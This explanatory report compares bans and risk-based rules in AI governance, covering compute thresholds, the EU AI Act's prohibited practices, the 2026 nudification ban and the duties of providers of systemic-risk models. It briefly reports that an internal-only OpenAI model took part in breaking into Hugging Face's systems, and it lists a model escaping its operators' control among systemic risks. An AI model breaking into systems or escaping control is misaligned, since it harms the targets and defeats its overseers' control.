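# Bans and risk-based obligations in AI governance proposals, 2023–2025

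## What is the difference between banning an AI activity and regulating its risk?

Between 2023 and 2025, governments, AI companies, researchers and campaigners proposed many rules for advanced artificial intelligence, most of which take one of two legal forms. Some forbid an activity outright, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour or building superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability. Others, called risk-based rules, let companies build and sell AI systems but impose duties, such as testing and reporting, that increase with the danger. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a paper on certifying AI systems, calls risk-based rules the dominant approach to AI governance worldwide. The European Union's AI Act uses both forms.

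Margot Kaminski, a legal scholar, argues in Lawfare's *The Developing Law of AI Regulation* that legislators who choose risk regulation have already made the value judgement, before drafting any duties, that people will develop and use the technology. They then only have to settle how. A ban reopens the question of whether people should develop or use it at all.

### Three legal forms

A ban, or prohibition, forbids a specified act instead of attaching duties to it. For example, in January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revoked its authorisation for the dye Red No. 3 in food and swallowed medicines. The FDA (2025) said that it did so "as a matter of law". That law, the Delaney Clause of 1960, stops the agency from authorising a colour additive that induces cancer in humans or animals (Covington, *FDA Announces Revocation of Authorization*, 2025). The agency had found no risk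 to human health, but under such a clause a manufacturer cannot avoid the ban by showing that a small dose is harmless.

A risk-based obligation allows an activity but requires assessment and precautions in proportion to its risk. The usual reason for this design, given in *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2019), is that regulators can concentrate on the most dangerous activities and put lighter burdens on the rest.

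A conditional prohibition is a ban that stops applying once someone meets stated conditions. Medicines are a familiar example. Under the U.S. Code's *New drugs* section, nobody may bring a new drug into interstate commerce without an approval in effect, and the applicant must file full reports of the investigations into the drug's safety and effectiveness. The statute, as reproduced in the Social Security Administration's *P.L. 75–717* (1938), also requires the responsible secretary to withdraw approval if later evidence shows that the drug is unsafe.

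Licensing schemes for AI would work in the same way. *Certified Safe* (2024), a report on approval before release, says supporters of licensing include Sam Altman, head of OpenAI; Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND; and the US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley.

### Five questions for every rule

A reader can learn how a rule will work in practice by asking what triggers it, what it requires, who bears the burden of proof, what lifts the restriction, and what happens after a breach. A label such as "ban" or "risk-based regulation" gives little of this information.

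A trigger is the fact that makes a rule apply. In AI proposals, it may be a use, an amount of computation, an ability found in tests, or a release to the public. Even a severe rule does not apply to an activity that never meets its trigger. When a rule does apply, its requirements may range from filing a report to stopping work.

A rule can place the burden of proof on those who say an activity is safe, before it may proceed, or on those who say it is dangerous, before anyone may stop it. With AI, this choice often decides the outcome, because a model's abilities are hard to establish and the side with the burden may fail to meet it. The same difficulty arises when lifting a restriction. A rule may make this depend on a test or an authority's decision, or it may state no condition. A condition that refers to "acceptable risk" may be too vague to apply. According to *Bounding the Black Box*,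 no major framework has yet defined that phrase in measurable terms.

The consequences of a breach vary just as widely. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company that breaks its own policy may face only criticism.

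Applied to the three everyday rules, the questions give these answers:

| | Red No. 3 (ban) | Gap between cars (risk-based obligation) | New medicine (conditional prohibition) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Use of the dye in food or swallowed medicines | Driving behind another vehicle | Bringing a new drug into interstate commerce |
| Requirement | Leave the dye out | Keep a gap that grows with speed | Obtain approval first |
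| Burden of proof | Evidence of cancer in animals is enough; a safe dose is no answer | The authorities must show that the driver was too close | The applicant must show safety and effectiveness |
| What lifts it | A change in the law | Nothing, though the gap shrinks at low speed | Approval, unless the secretary later withdraws it |
| Breach | Authorities can seize the product | A fine, or liability for a crash | Seizure, or prosecution of the seller |

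### Why a ban is not always the stricter rule

A ban is not always stricter than a risk-based rule. If a city bans cars from its centre but exempts residents, taxis, deliveries and anyone with a garage there, traffic may hardly change. A state that permits nuclear power subject to a safety assessment can still refuse every application. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023) cites nuclear technology and human cloning as exceptional fields in which risk-based duties, imposed in advance, may end in absolute prohibition.

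*Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition* (2024) goes further and calls licensing and prohibition two sides of the same coin. It argues that a licensing system makes an activity unlawful until the applicant proves otherwise, and that the standard for approval can be so rigid that newcomers never enter the market. The paper opposes both measures, and stressing the burden of a licence helps its case. Still, the everyday examples partly support the argument. A sweet maker has until January 2027 to replace Red No. 3 with another colour and can keep selling its sweets, whereas a drug company whose application fails cannot sell the drug.

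Risk-based rules can also be weaker in practice than on paper. *Bounding the Black Box* cites Ebers, a critic of the AI Act, who objects that providers largely certify themselves, without independent technical scrutiny. A long list of duties may change little if the company both measures the risk and decides whether it has done enough.

### Law, commitment, draft and appeal

A rule's legal status is a separate matter. Binding law, such as the AI Act, applies to companies whether or not they agree with it, while a voluntary commitment applies only to those who make it. Developer frameworks, the published policies in which AI companies link dangerous abilities in their models to required safeguards, began as voluntary commitments. Draft text, such as a bill before a legislature or a treaty that researchers have written and no state has signed, is worded like law but is not binding. A public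 appeal, such as the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, calls for action and may leave the legal wording to others.

Some documents fall between these categories. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models (models that can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into other companies' products) as a voluntary compliance mechanism. A company that declines to sign the code must still meet its duties under the EU's AI Act. Binding rules can also be revoked. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report on their largest models, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

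### Training compute as a stand-in for ability

Many of the proposals start from the amount of computation a developer uses to train a model. A model consists of a very large set of numerical values, which training adjusts as the model processes data. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defines training compute as the total number of operations needed to train the model. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic operation by a computer.

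This total is easy to confuse with a computer's speed, which engineers state in operations per second (FLOP/s). Heim and Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100 chip with a speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s. Running at that speed for a week, it would perform about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. A developer would therefore need about 53,000 of these chips for a week, or 5,300 for ten weeks, to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, and more in practice because chips seldom run at full speed. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", its term for large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. A lower figure, 10²³ FLOP, helps to identify which models are general-purpose, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*.

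Regulators want to know whether a model could, for instance, help someone break into a computer network. Nobody can test a model before it exists, but developers can estimate its training compute in advance. Three correlations link compute to risk. First, researchers have found that models trained with more compute tend to have lower "loss", a measure of their prediction errors. These patterns are known as scaling laws. Second, models with lower loss tend to be better at useful tasks. Third, more capable models tend to pose greater risks, since people can misuse them for worse purposes and will rely on them more heavily. Heim and Koessler stress that all three correlations are imperfect. For example, larger models did worse on some tasks, and the harm a model does depends heavily on who wants to misuse it and how well society can defend itself.

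Heim and Koessler nevertheless consider compute the best first filter available. It is easy to calculate and hard for developers to reduce without weakening the model, and the companies that rent out chips can check it without seeing how the model works. Because cost rises with compute, the filter also keeps small firms out of scope. Heim and Koessler put the computing cost of a final training run at about $7 million for 10²⁵ operations and $70 million for 10²⁶.

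These advantages shrink over time. Better methods produce the same ability with less compute, and improvements made after the main training run can raise a model's ability as much as five to twenty times more training compute would. Models can also gain ability by using more compute during inference, when they answer a question. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviewed the existing threshold regimes and found none that ties a duty to inference.

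The number of models above any fixed compute threshold keeps growing. By mid-2025, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, had identified 33 public models that it estimated were trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP. The first model it estimated to exceed 10²⁶ FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025, and it projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that experts and EU governments urged the Commission to update its threshold, but that it had not committed to doing so as of April 2026.

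How much this matters depends on what the compute threshold is used for. Heim and Koessler would use it to select models for closer inspection, then choose safeguards based on tests of what those models can do. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise advises against using compute to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead. But of eight proposals for international agreements in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), four would forbid training above a set amount of compute, with limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousandfold difference. By Epoch AI's estimates, the lowest limit would have ruled out GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, while the highest would have allowed every model for which the mid-2025 list gives a figure. Compute is a crude measure, but a rule meant to prevent a model from being built has to apply before there is anything to test.

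### The stages at which a rule can apply

Four stages of a model's development and use matter for these proposals: training, internal use, release and use by customers. A rule that applies only to release and customer use can leave much of what happens during training and internal use unregulated.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) made an early case for starting regulation at training. It considered licences for releasing a model but warned that they might be inadequate on their own, since someone could steal or leak the model before release. A licence for development could require protection against theft and a risk assessment before a new training run begins.

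Internal use means that a developer puts a finished or nearly finished model to work inside the company. This stage may last for months, and outsiders see little of it. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for half a year before the public did. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026), companies often run versions with fewer safeguards in-house and give them access that no customer would get, such as the ability to change code or launch training runs. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in.

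Product law traditionally starts to apply at release, and Kwon and Casper attribute the gaps they find to that inherited starting point. The AI Act illustrates the problem. It exempts research, testing and development before a company markets a model or puts it into service, as Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* notes. Yet the Commission regards a model's lifecycle as starting with the large pre-training run, according to Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025). Its guidelines also count some internal processes, including those essential to a service for third parties, as placing a model on the market, Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* reports. Pistillo treats the Act's coverage of internal use as an open question.

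Some harms arise only when customers use a system. A model that ranks job applicants unfairly may be small and cheap, and regulators can't detect the unfairness from its training compute. Heim and Koessler therefore want rules on such harms to depend on the application, as many of the EU's bans do.

### The main proposals, 2023 to 2025

- September 2023: Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy, an early developer framework.
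- October 2023: President Biden signs Executive Order 14110, with reporting duties above 10²⁶ operations.
- February 2024: a California senator introduces SB 1047, a safety bill for large models that the governor vetoes in September.
- May 2024: sixteen companies sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul.
- July 2024: the EU publishes the AI Act, whose bans apply from February 2025 and whose duties for general-purpose models apply from August 2025, on the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).
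- October 2024: Andrea Miotti and colleagues publish *A Narrow Path*, a plan that includes international limits on training.
- July 2025: independent experts submit the Code of Practice for general-purpose models to the Commission.
- September 2025: California's governor signs SB 53, a transparency law, on the same day that US senators introduce the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, by the dates in Kwon and Casper.
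- October 2025: the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, publishes the Statement on Superintelligence.
- November 2025: researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute publish a draft treaty against superintelligence.
- December 2025: New York's governor signs the RAISE Act, a safety law for large developers.

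## What do the EU's prohibited practices forbid, and how absolute are the bans?

Article 5 of the AI Act bans practices that the EU considers too harmful to allow. Eight bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and two more, on AI-made sexual imagery, since 2 December 2026. Most cover placing an AI system on the market, putting it into service (supplying it for its first use) and using it. The rules on marketing and supply apply to the provider, the company that offers the system under its own name, and the rules on use apply to the deployer, the Act's term for an organisation or professional that uses the system.

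Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, says in *Prohibited practices* that the listed practices "inherently violate fundamental rights and Union values", but also that applying Article 5 takes a case-by-case assessment. For some of the bans, this means little more than establishing whether the practice took place, while others require someone to weigh harm, fairness or necessity first.

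### The eight original bans

The table follows the text of Article 5 on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Seven of the bans cover marketing, supply and use, but the ban on live facial recognition covers only use.

| Ban | Trigger | Exceptions and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | A system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and the resulting decision causes significant harm or is likely to | No listed exception, but the ban requires actual or likely significant harm |
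| Exploiting vulnerability | A system exploits a person's age, disability or social or economic situation in a way that distorts their behaviour and causes significant harm or is likely to | No listed exception, but the same harm requirement |
| Social scoring | A system rates people over time by social behaviour or personal traits, and the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated setting or to unjustified or disproportionate treatment | No listed exception, but justified and proportionate consequences in the original setting remain lawful |
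| Predicting crime | A system estimates the risk that someone will commit an offence solely from profiling or personality traits | Support for a human assessment that already rests on verifiable facts linked to a crime |
| Scraping faces | A system builds or expands a facial recognition database through untargeted collection of faces from the internet or CCTV | None |
| Reading emotions | A system infers people's emotions at work or in education | Medical or safety reasons |
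| Sorting by biometric data | A system uses data about individuals' bodies, such as their faces, to infer race, political opinions, union membership, beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation | Labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric data, and some sorting for law enforcement |
| Live facial recognition | Police use "real-time" remote biometric identification in a publicly accessible space | Three listed purposes, each subject to authorisation |

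The ban on scraping faces comes closest to an unqualified rule. It applies whatever the purpose, and nobody has to show harm. A company that scrapes faces from the web to fill a recognition database breaks the rule even if nobody ever searches the database. The one limit is that the ban covers only "untargeted" scraping, so collecting pictures of a particular person may be allowed.

The bans on emotion recognition and biometric categorisation also require no proof of harm, but they apply only in certain places or to certain purposes. An employer may not use software that infers from call-centre workers' voices whether they are bored. The emotion recognition ban doesn't cover a shop that uses similar software on its customers, because it applies only in workplaces and education.

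The crime prediction ban covers assessments based "solely" on someone's personality and background. Police may not use software to label a man a likely burglar on that basis, but once detectives have his fingerprints from a burgled house, software may support their assessment of whether he was involved.

### Risk tests inside the bans

The bans on manipulation, exploiting vulnerability and social scoring each require a judgement about consequences. To apply the manipulation ban, an authority must establish that a forbidden technique appreciably impaired a person's ability to decide, led them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and caused or was likely to cause significant harm. If the harm is trivial, the ban does not apply, even to a highly manipulative technique.

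The main guide to these terms is the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices*, issued on 4 February 2025. The guidelines are not binding, as Bundesnetzagentur notes. According to a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox, *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, they describe significant harm as "nuanced and context dependent". The harm may be physical, psychological, financial or economic. Assessors should consider how severe it is, whether it accumulates, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and how long it lasts or whether it is reversible. The ban does not cover lawful persuasion, such as personalised recommendations from a transparent algorithm.

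A company would consider much the same list in a risk assessment. The ban differs from a risk-based obligation once the harm is significant, because the company may not then continue the practice by adding paperwork or a warning. A company needs no prior permission to launch a system it believes to be harmless, and an authority or a complainant must then establish any breach.

*Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act*, a legal study, divides Article 5's prohibitions into absolute and relative ones and describes the article's restrictive scope as limited. Few of the eight original bans look absolute based on their wording alone.

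### A borderline case: advertising loans

Suppose a lender uses an AI system to choose who sees advertisements for a short-term loan at a very high interest rate, and instructs it only to win as many borrowers as possible. After some weeks, the system is showing the advertisements mostly to people in low-income districts in the last days before payday, although nobody at the company asked for this.

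The relevant ban, on exploiting vulnerability, covers the use of a system, so it can apply to the lender. The Act's list of vulnerabilities includes a "specific social or economic situation". Living in a poor district might not put every resident in such a situation, but the timing suggests that the advertisements succeed because people have run out of money. This is a good reason to conclude that the system exploits their situation.

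Arguing that it never meant to exploit anyone would not help the lender much, because Article 5 covers a system with the objective "or the effect" of materially distorting behaviour. An authority would still need evidence of the effect. It could compare people who saw the advertisement just before payday with similar people who saw it at another time, and check whether the timing led people to take loans they would otherwise have refused.

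The factors Arthur Cox reports for assessing harm come from the guidance on manipulation, but the vulnerability ban uses the same phrase, so it is reasonable to apply them here. A borrower who takes out one expensive loan to repay another suffers a financial loss that grows and is difficult to undo. The campaign also reaches many people who can least afford such a loss. If the evidence supports both the distortion and the harm, the lender's use of the system is unlawful. Mondaq's *Boundaries of AI* cites a similar example from the guidelines, which treat advertising predatory financial products to people in low-income areas as a prohibited practice.

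If the loan instead had an ordinary interest rate and the lender checked that each applicant could repay, the system would still pick the same people on the same days, but significant harm would be unlikely and the ban probably would not apply. The lender therefore has to assess the risk of its product before it can know whether Article 5 forbids the advertising. To stay lawful, a lender would cap its rates and check incomes, the sort of precautions a risk-based rule would require.

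### Live facial recognition by police

The ban on live facial recognition is a conditional prohibition. Article 5 lists three purposes for which a country may let its police use the technology:

- searching for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people;
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
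- locating or identifying a suspect in a listed type of offence that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

Even for these purposes, the police may use the system only if their country has passed a law that allows the use and sets detailed rules. A country may choose a stricter law or none. The police must also assess the effects on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database. Then, for each use, they must obtain authorisation from a court or an independent authority whose decision is binding.

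To get approval, the police must satisfy the court or authority, with objective evidence or clear indications, that the use is necessary and proportionate, and that its period, area and the people involved are limited to what is strictly necessary. The court or authority must weigh the harm that might follow without the system against the consequences for everyone whose face the cameras scan. The police may use the system only to confirm the identity of the person they are looking for. Nobody may make a decision with adverse legal effects on a person based on the system's output alone.

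In an urgent case, such as a child's abduction from a railway station, the police may start at once and request authorisation within 24 hours. If the court refuses, they must stop immediately and delete the data and results. They must also notify the national data protection and market surveillance authorities of every use. The Commission publishes annual reports based on national figures.

This procedure is more demanding than a company's own risk assessment because an independent body decides on each use. But the ban covers only real-time police use in public places. It does not cover searching earlier recordings or selling the equipment.

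### The bans added in 2026

The two newest bans followed a scandal over Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* (2026) describes the ban on sexual deepfakes as a direct result of the scandal and reports that 57 members of the European Parliament backed the push for it. Lawmakers reached a political deal in March 2026, and the text became law in July as part of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act and also postponed many of its other duties.

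One ban covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without the person's explicit consent. The best-known examples are "nudification" apps, which turn photographs of clothed people into nude images. The other ban covers child sexual abuse material, for which consent is no defence. This ban does not apply where national law gives someone a right to produce the material, for example when authorities investigate a crime or testers check a system's safeguards.

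The amendment excludes cartoonish depictions, virtual clothes fitting that exposes no intimate parts, and edits to an existing intimate image that neither expose more nor change the sexual activity it shows. The ban applies to deployers only if they use a system for the purpose of making the forbidden material. Someone who privately uses AI to undress a colleague in a photograph is not a deployer under the Act, so their conduct is left to other laws, including criminal law.

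The amendment makes it illegal for providers to market a system if making such material is its intended purpose. It is also illegal to market a system if the material is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, without requiring significant technical modification", and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures and other safeguards to reliably prevent" it. The safeguards must take foreseeable misuse into account, and the provider must correct misuse that it observes or that others report.

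A company may therefore market an image generator that can produce these images if its safeguards are adequate. The amendment's introductory recitals suggest safeguards such as removing certain images from the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abusive users. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the forbidden output, so a provider does not have to eliminate the risk entirely.

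### A ban or a safety duty?

News coverage has tended to merge the two situations. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, reports that providers may not market systems used for this material unless they have adequate technical safeguards. The law is stricter than this for an app that exists to undress people without their consent. Its purpose alone makes it unlawful, even if the provider adds a filter. An app for making intimate images of consenting adults can be lawful, but the recitals call for reliable ways to collect and demonstrate the depicted person's consent.

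For a general image generator, the rule works as a safety duty. The provider may sell the product but must take precautions suited to it and update them when people find ways around them. Formally, this is a conditional prohibition, like the rule for new medicines, but the provider decides for itself whether it has met the condition, and an authority checks later, if at all. The European Union's own defence of the measure supports this reading. According to the recitals, the interference with business is proportionate where a system is not intended for such material, because it is "limited to requiring providers to implement" reasonable and adequate measures.

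Combining a ban with a duty to add safeguards makes sense. Banning every system able to produce a realistic nude would probably remove most capable image generators, along with their lawful uses, while requiring only safeguards would give dedicated nudification apps a way to stay in business. But calling the whole measure a ban overstates what the makers of general-purpose tools have to do.

### Fines and enforcement

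A breach of Article 5 carries a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 7% figure is higher for companies with turnover above €500 million. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) confirms that these limits apply to the new bans. For small and medium-sized firms, Article 99 of the Act sets the limit at the lower figure, so a nudification site with yearly revenue of €2 million would face a fine of at most €140,000.

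National authorities share enforcement with the AI Office, a body within the European Commission. Since the 2026 amendment, the AI Office has been solely responsible for most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and for systems inside the largest online platforms and search engines. It can enter business premises, demand access to a system, accept binding commitments and impose daily penalties on companies that do not cooperate. Individuals can complain to the authorities or go to court, according to the Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*.

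National authorities are likely to be responsible for enforcing the bans against many nudification sites, and not every country is ready. The Austrian Green party, Grüne (2026), objected on the first day of the new bans that Austria still had not named a competent authority. Ireland, where several large technology companies have their European headquarters, had set up its AI office only five months earlier.

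On that first day, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in at least two EU countries, according to *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* by Mantzarlis and Benjamin Shultz (2026). The pair uploaded an AI-generated picture of a woman to each site, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU Nudifier App Ban Takes Effect* (2026), a summary of reporting by WIRED. Eight sites removed clothing, and six undressed the figure completely without payment. The ten sites together drew more than 38 million visits in October, over six million of them from the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One site, governed by Estonian law, appeared to have gone offline.

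The only safeguard the researchers found was a box in which users confirm that they have consent. Shultz concluded that the ban was working "as a recommendation, rather than a prohibition". These sites appear to be breaking the rule, because a tick from the person uploading a photograph does not reliably show that the person in it consented. The problem on 2 December was therefore a lack of enforcement rather than the wording of the law. A first-day audit could hardly have found much enforcement, but it provides a baseline for later checks.

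The Commission did act that day, but under the Digital Services Act, a separate law on online platforms. It asked Google Play, Google Search, Apple's App Store and Meta how they prevent the spread of nudification apps. This may be quicker than pursuing each site, since many users find them through app stores and search engines.

### Are the terms too vague and the exceptions too wide?

Some critics object to the Commission's reading of the bans. According to Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), the guidelines suggest that a purposefully manipulative technique is illegal only if the provider or deployer intends significant harm. Companies might conclude that they may manipulate people whenever they mean well, for example to offer a better service. Much of this worry is resolved by Article 5 itself, which covers distortion as an effect as well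 as an objective, requires only that significant harm result or be reasonably likely, and takes precedence over the non-binding guidelines. The critics are right about harmless manipulation, however, since an app that tricks smokers into quitting may well be lawful under this ban.

A similar complaint applies to "reasonable and adequate" safeguards, since a small developer cannot easily tell how much filtering is enough. The Commission has published draft guidelines on the new bans but is taking comments until 8 January 2027, so the bans took effect before the guidance was final. The argument for the open wording is that a fixed list of filters would soon be out of date, while a standard tied to the state of the art rises as methods improve. However, providers will learn exactly what is allowed only from later guidance and cases.

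Other critics want the bans to cover more. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) found 22 members of the European Parliament on "gateway" sites, which place a link to a nudification tool beside a politician's portrait or biography. They want the ban to cover these sites and the misuse of open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. The amendment covers some of this misuse, because anyone who turns an open model into a nudification app and markets it becomes the provider of a prohibited product. The ban does not apply to the model's original developer if the change required significant technical modification, and the recitals defend such limits as protecting free expression and the freedom to run a business. A gateway site that only links to a tool neither markets nor uses an AI system in any obvious sense, so the criticism about those sites stands.

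*Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act* describes the limited scope of Article 5, but the article leaves other EU prohibitions in force. A shop that analyses its customers' faces may fall outside the emotion ban and still break data protection law. This is a fair defence of the EU's rules as a whole, although Article 5 itself covers only part of the problem.

### Uses and products, with no limit on ability

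None of the ten bans in Article 5 mentions training compute, test scores or how intelligent a system is. A simple program that rates tenants on their private lives can break the social scoring ban. Article 5 does not forbid a developer from trying to build superintelligence, and its bans would apply only once someone marketed, supplied or used the system in a forbidden way. The 2026 amendment makes this explicit for sexual imagery, since its recitals state that the prohibition should not stop providers from "developing the technical capabilities" to generate images, video or audio. The Act deals with highly capable models through its separate duties for general-purpose AI.

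## What must providers of the most capable models do under the EU AI Act?

Articles 51 to 55 of the AI Act require providers of the most capable general-purpose models to tell the European Commission about each model, look for systemic risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. Unlike the bans in Article 5, these duties apply whatever a model is for. Providers do not need approval before they train or release a model. Providers of models already on the EU market when the duties took effect in August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

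The European Commission's Q&A *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives examples of systemic risk. A model might make chemical or biological weapons easier to develop, escape its operators' control, or spread disinformation or harmful discrimination on a large scale.

### Which models the duties cover

The European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the current text of the Act, puts a model in the systemic-risk class if it meets either of two conditions. The first is having "high impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has them, but a model trained with less compute can still qualify on its test results. The Commission must change the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, but the consolidated text of July 2026 still had the original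 figure.

The Commission can also designate a model as part of the class, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* lists the criteria, which include the model's number of parameters (the values that training adjusts), its training data, its training compute, how many people use it and which tools it can operate. A provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only for reasons that have arisen since the decision.

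The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. If a developer in California plans a model that will take 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, at a steady rate over 100 days, the training run will cross the threshold on day 25. But the developer knows this once it has planned the run and reserved the chips, so the two weeks start before training does. The developer doesn't have to wait for a reply before starting the run.

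When it notifies the Commission, a provider may argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk. The provider bears the burden of proof, and the Commission must reject arguments that lack enough support. The provider's duties continue while the Commission decides. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider. If it rejects them, the duties apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold.

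Providers can argue, among other things, that their model is less capable than the most advanced ones. This may become easier to show as the best models improve and the threshold stays the same. A model trained with 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in late 2026 would probably be well behind the best models.

A company that adapts another developer's model usually avoids these duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, it becomes the provider of a new model only if the changes use more than a third of the original training compute. For the Californian model, that threshold would be about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

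### The four duties in Article 55

On the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, a provider of a model with systemic risk must:

- evaluate the model with standardised, up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it do harm;
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks in the EU that may stem from the model's development, marketing or use;
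- track serious incidents and report them, with possible remedies, to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on with adequate cybersecurity.

These duties are in addition to those of every general-purpose provider, such as keeping technical documentation and publishing a summary of the training data. Developers who release a model for anyone to download free of charge are exempt from some of the general duties, unless the model has systemic risk.

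Article 55 does not define how much mitigation is enough or what makes cybersecurity "adequate". A provider can follow an approved code of practice to show that it complies, or propose another adequate method for the Commission to assess.

### One model's path through the Code of Practice

About 1,000 participants contributed to the Code of Practice. Its Safety and Security chapter contains ten commitments for providers of models with systemic risk. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025) reproduces the full text. If the Californian developer signs the chapter, it takes its model through the following steps.

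The developer writes a Safety and Security Framework that explains how the company will keep systemic risks acceptable, and notifies the AI Office of it. Many leading companies already had such policies, and the Code requires signatories to have one.

**Identifying risks.** The developer must always examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also search systematically for other risks and describe scenarios in which each risk could lead to harm.

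**Evaluation.** To examine the risk of cyberattacks, the developer might have the model try to break into a simulated company network. Suppose it succeeds without help in eight attempts out of ten. The developer then estimates who could use this ability in the real world, against whom, and how much damage would follow. The Code also calls for testing by independent evaluators, with exceptions, for instance if the developer looks for qualified ones and can't find any.

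The developer compares the result with criteria it has set itself and decides whether the risk is acceptable. Under the Code, it may proceed with development, release or use only if the risk is acceptable.

If the risk is too high, the provider can train the model to refuse requests for help with attacks, filter users' requests and the model's answers, or limit access to vetted security firms. It then assesses the risk again. It must also protect the model from theft, unless anyone can already download a more capable one.

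Before releasing a model in the EU, the developer sends the AI Office a Model Report that describes the model, its risks and the precautions. The developer doesn't have to wait for the AI Office to approve the report.

After release, the developer monitors how people use the model. If attackers use it to cause serious and irreversible damage to a power grid, the developer must send a first report within two days of learning that its model was involved. The deadline is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, property or the environment.

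### Who sets the acceptable level of risk

Commitment 4 of the Code requires signatories to specify and apply their own criteria for acceptable risk, but the Code controls the form of those criteria. For each of the four named risks, the provider must define measurable tiers based on what the model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. It must also leave a safety margin and justify why its criteria keep the risk acceptable.

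Neither the Act nor the Code sets a probability of disaster, number of deaths or test score above which a provider must stop. The compute threshold only determines which models the duties cover.

Two companies could therefore follow the Code and reach opposite decisions about the same model. One might set its limit at breaking into an ordinary company network without help, and the other at breaking into a network that experts have hardened against attack. A model that succeeds in eight of ten attempts on the ordinary network but fails on the hardened one would exceed the first company's limit but not the second's. The AI Office can challenge the second company's reasoning, but it would have to rely largely on evidence that the company supplied.

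The practical case for this arrangement is that developers know their models best, and testing methods change so quickly that a score written into the Code in 2025 might already be meaningless. The weakness, as with self-certification elsewhere in the Act, is that a company under commercial pressure judges its own product. The Future Society and other campaign groups raised a related concern in a November 2026 open letter to EU leaders. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the letter argues that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and that the EU should be able to verify claims about compute and test results. Verification would catch a false test result, but it would not settle whether a limit the company applied honestly was too high.

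### Who signed and who refused

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Microsoft also signed. In 2025, xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, not the chapters on transparency and copyright.

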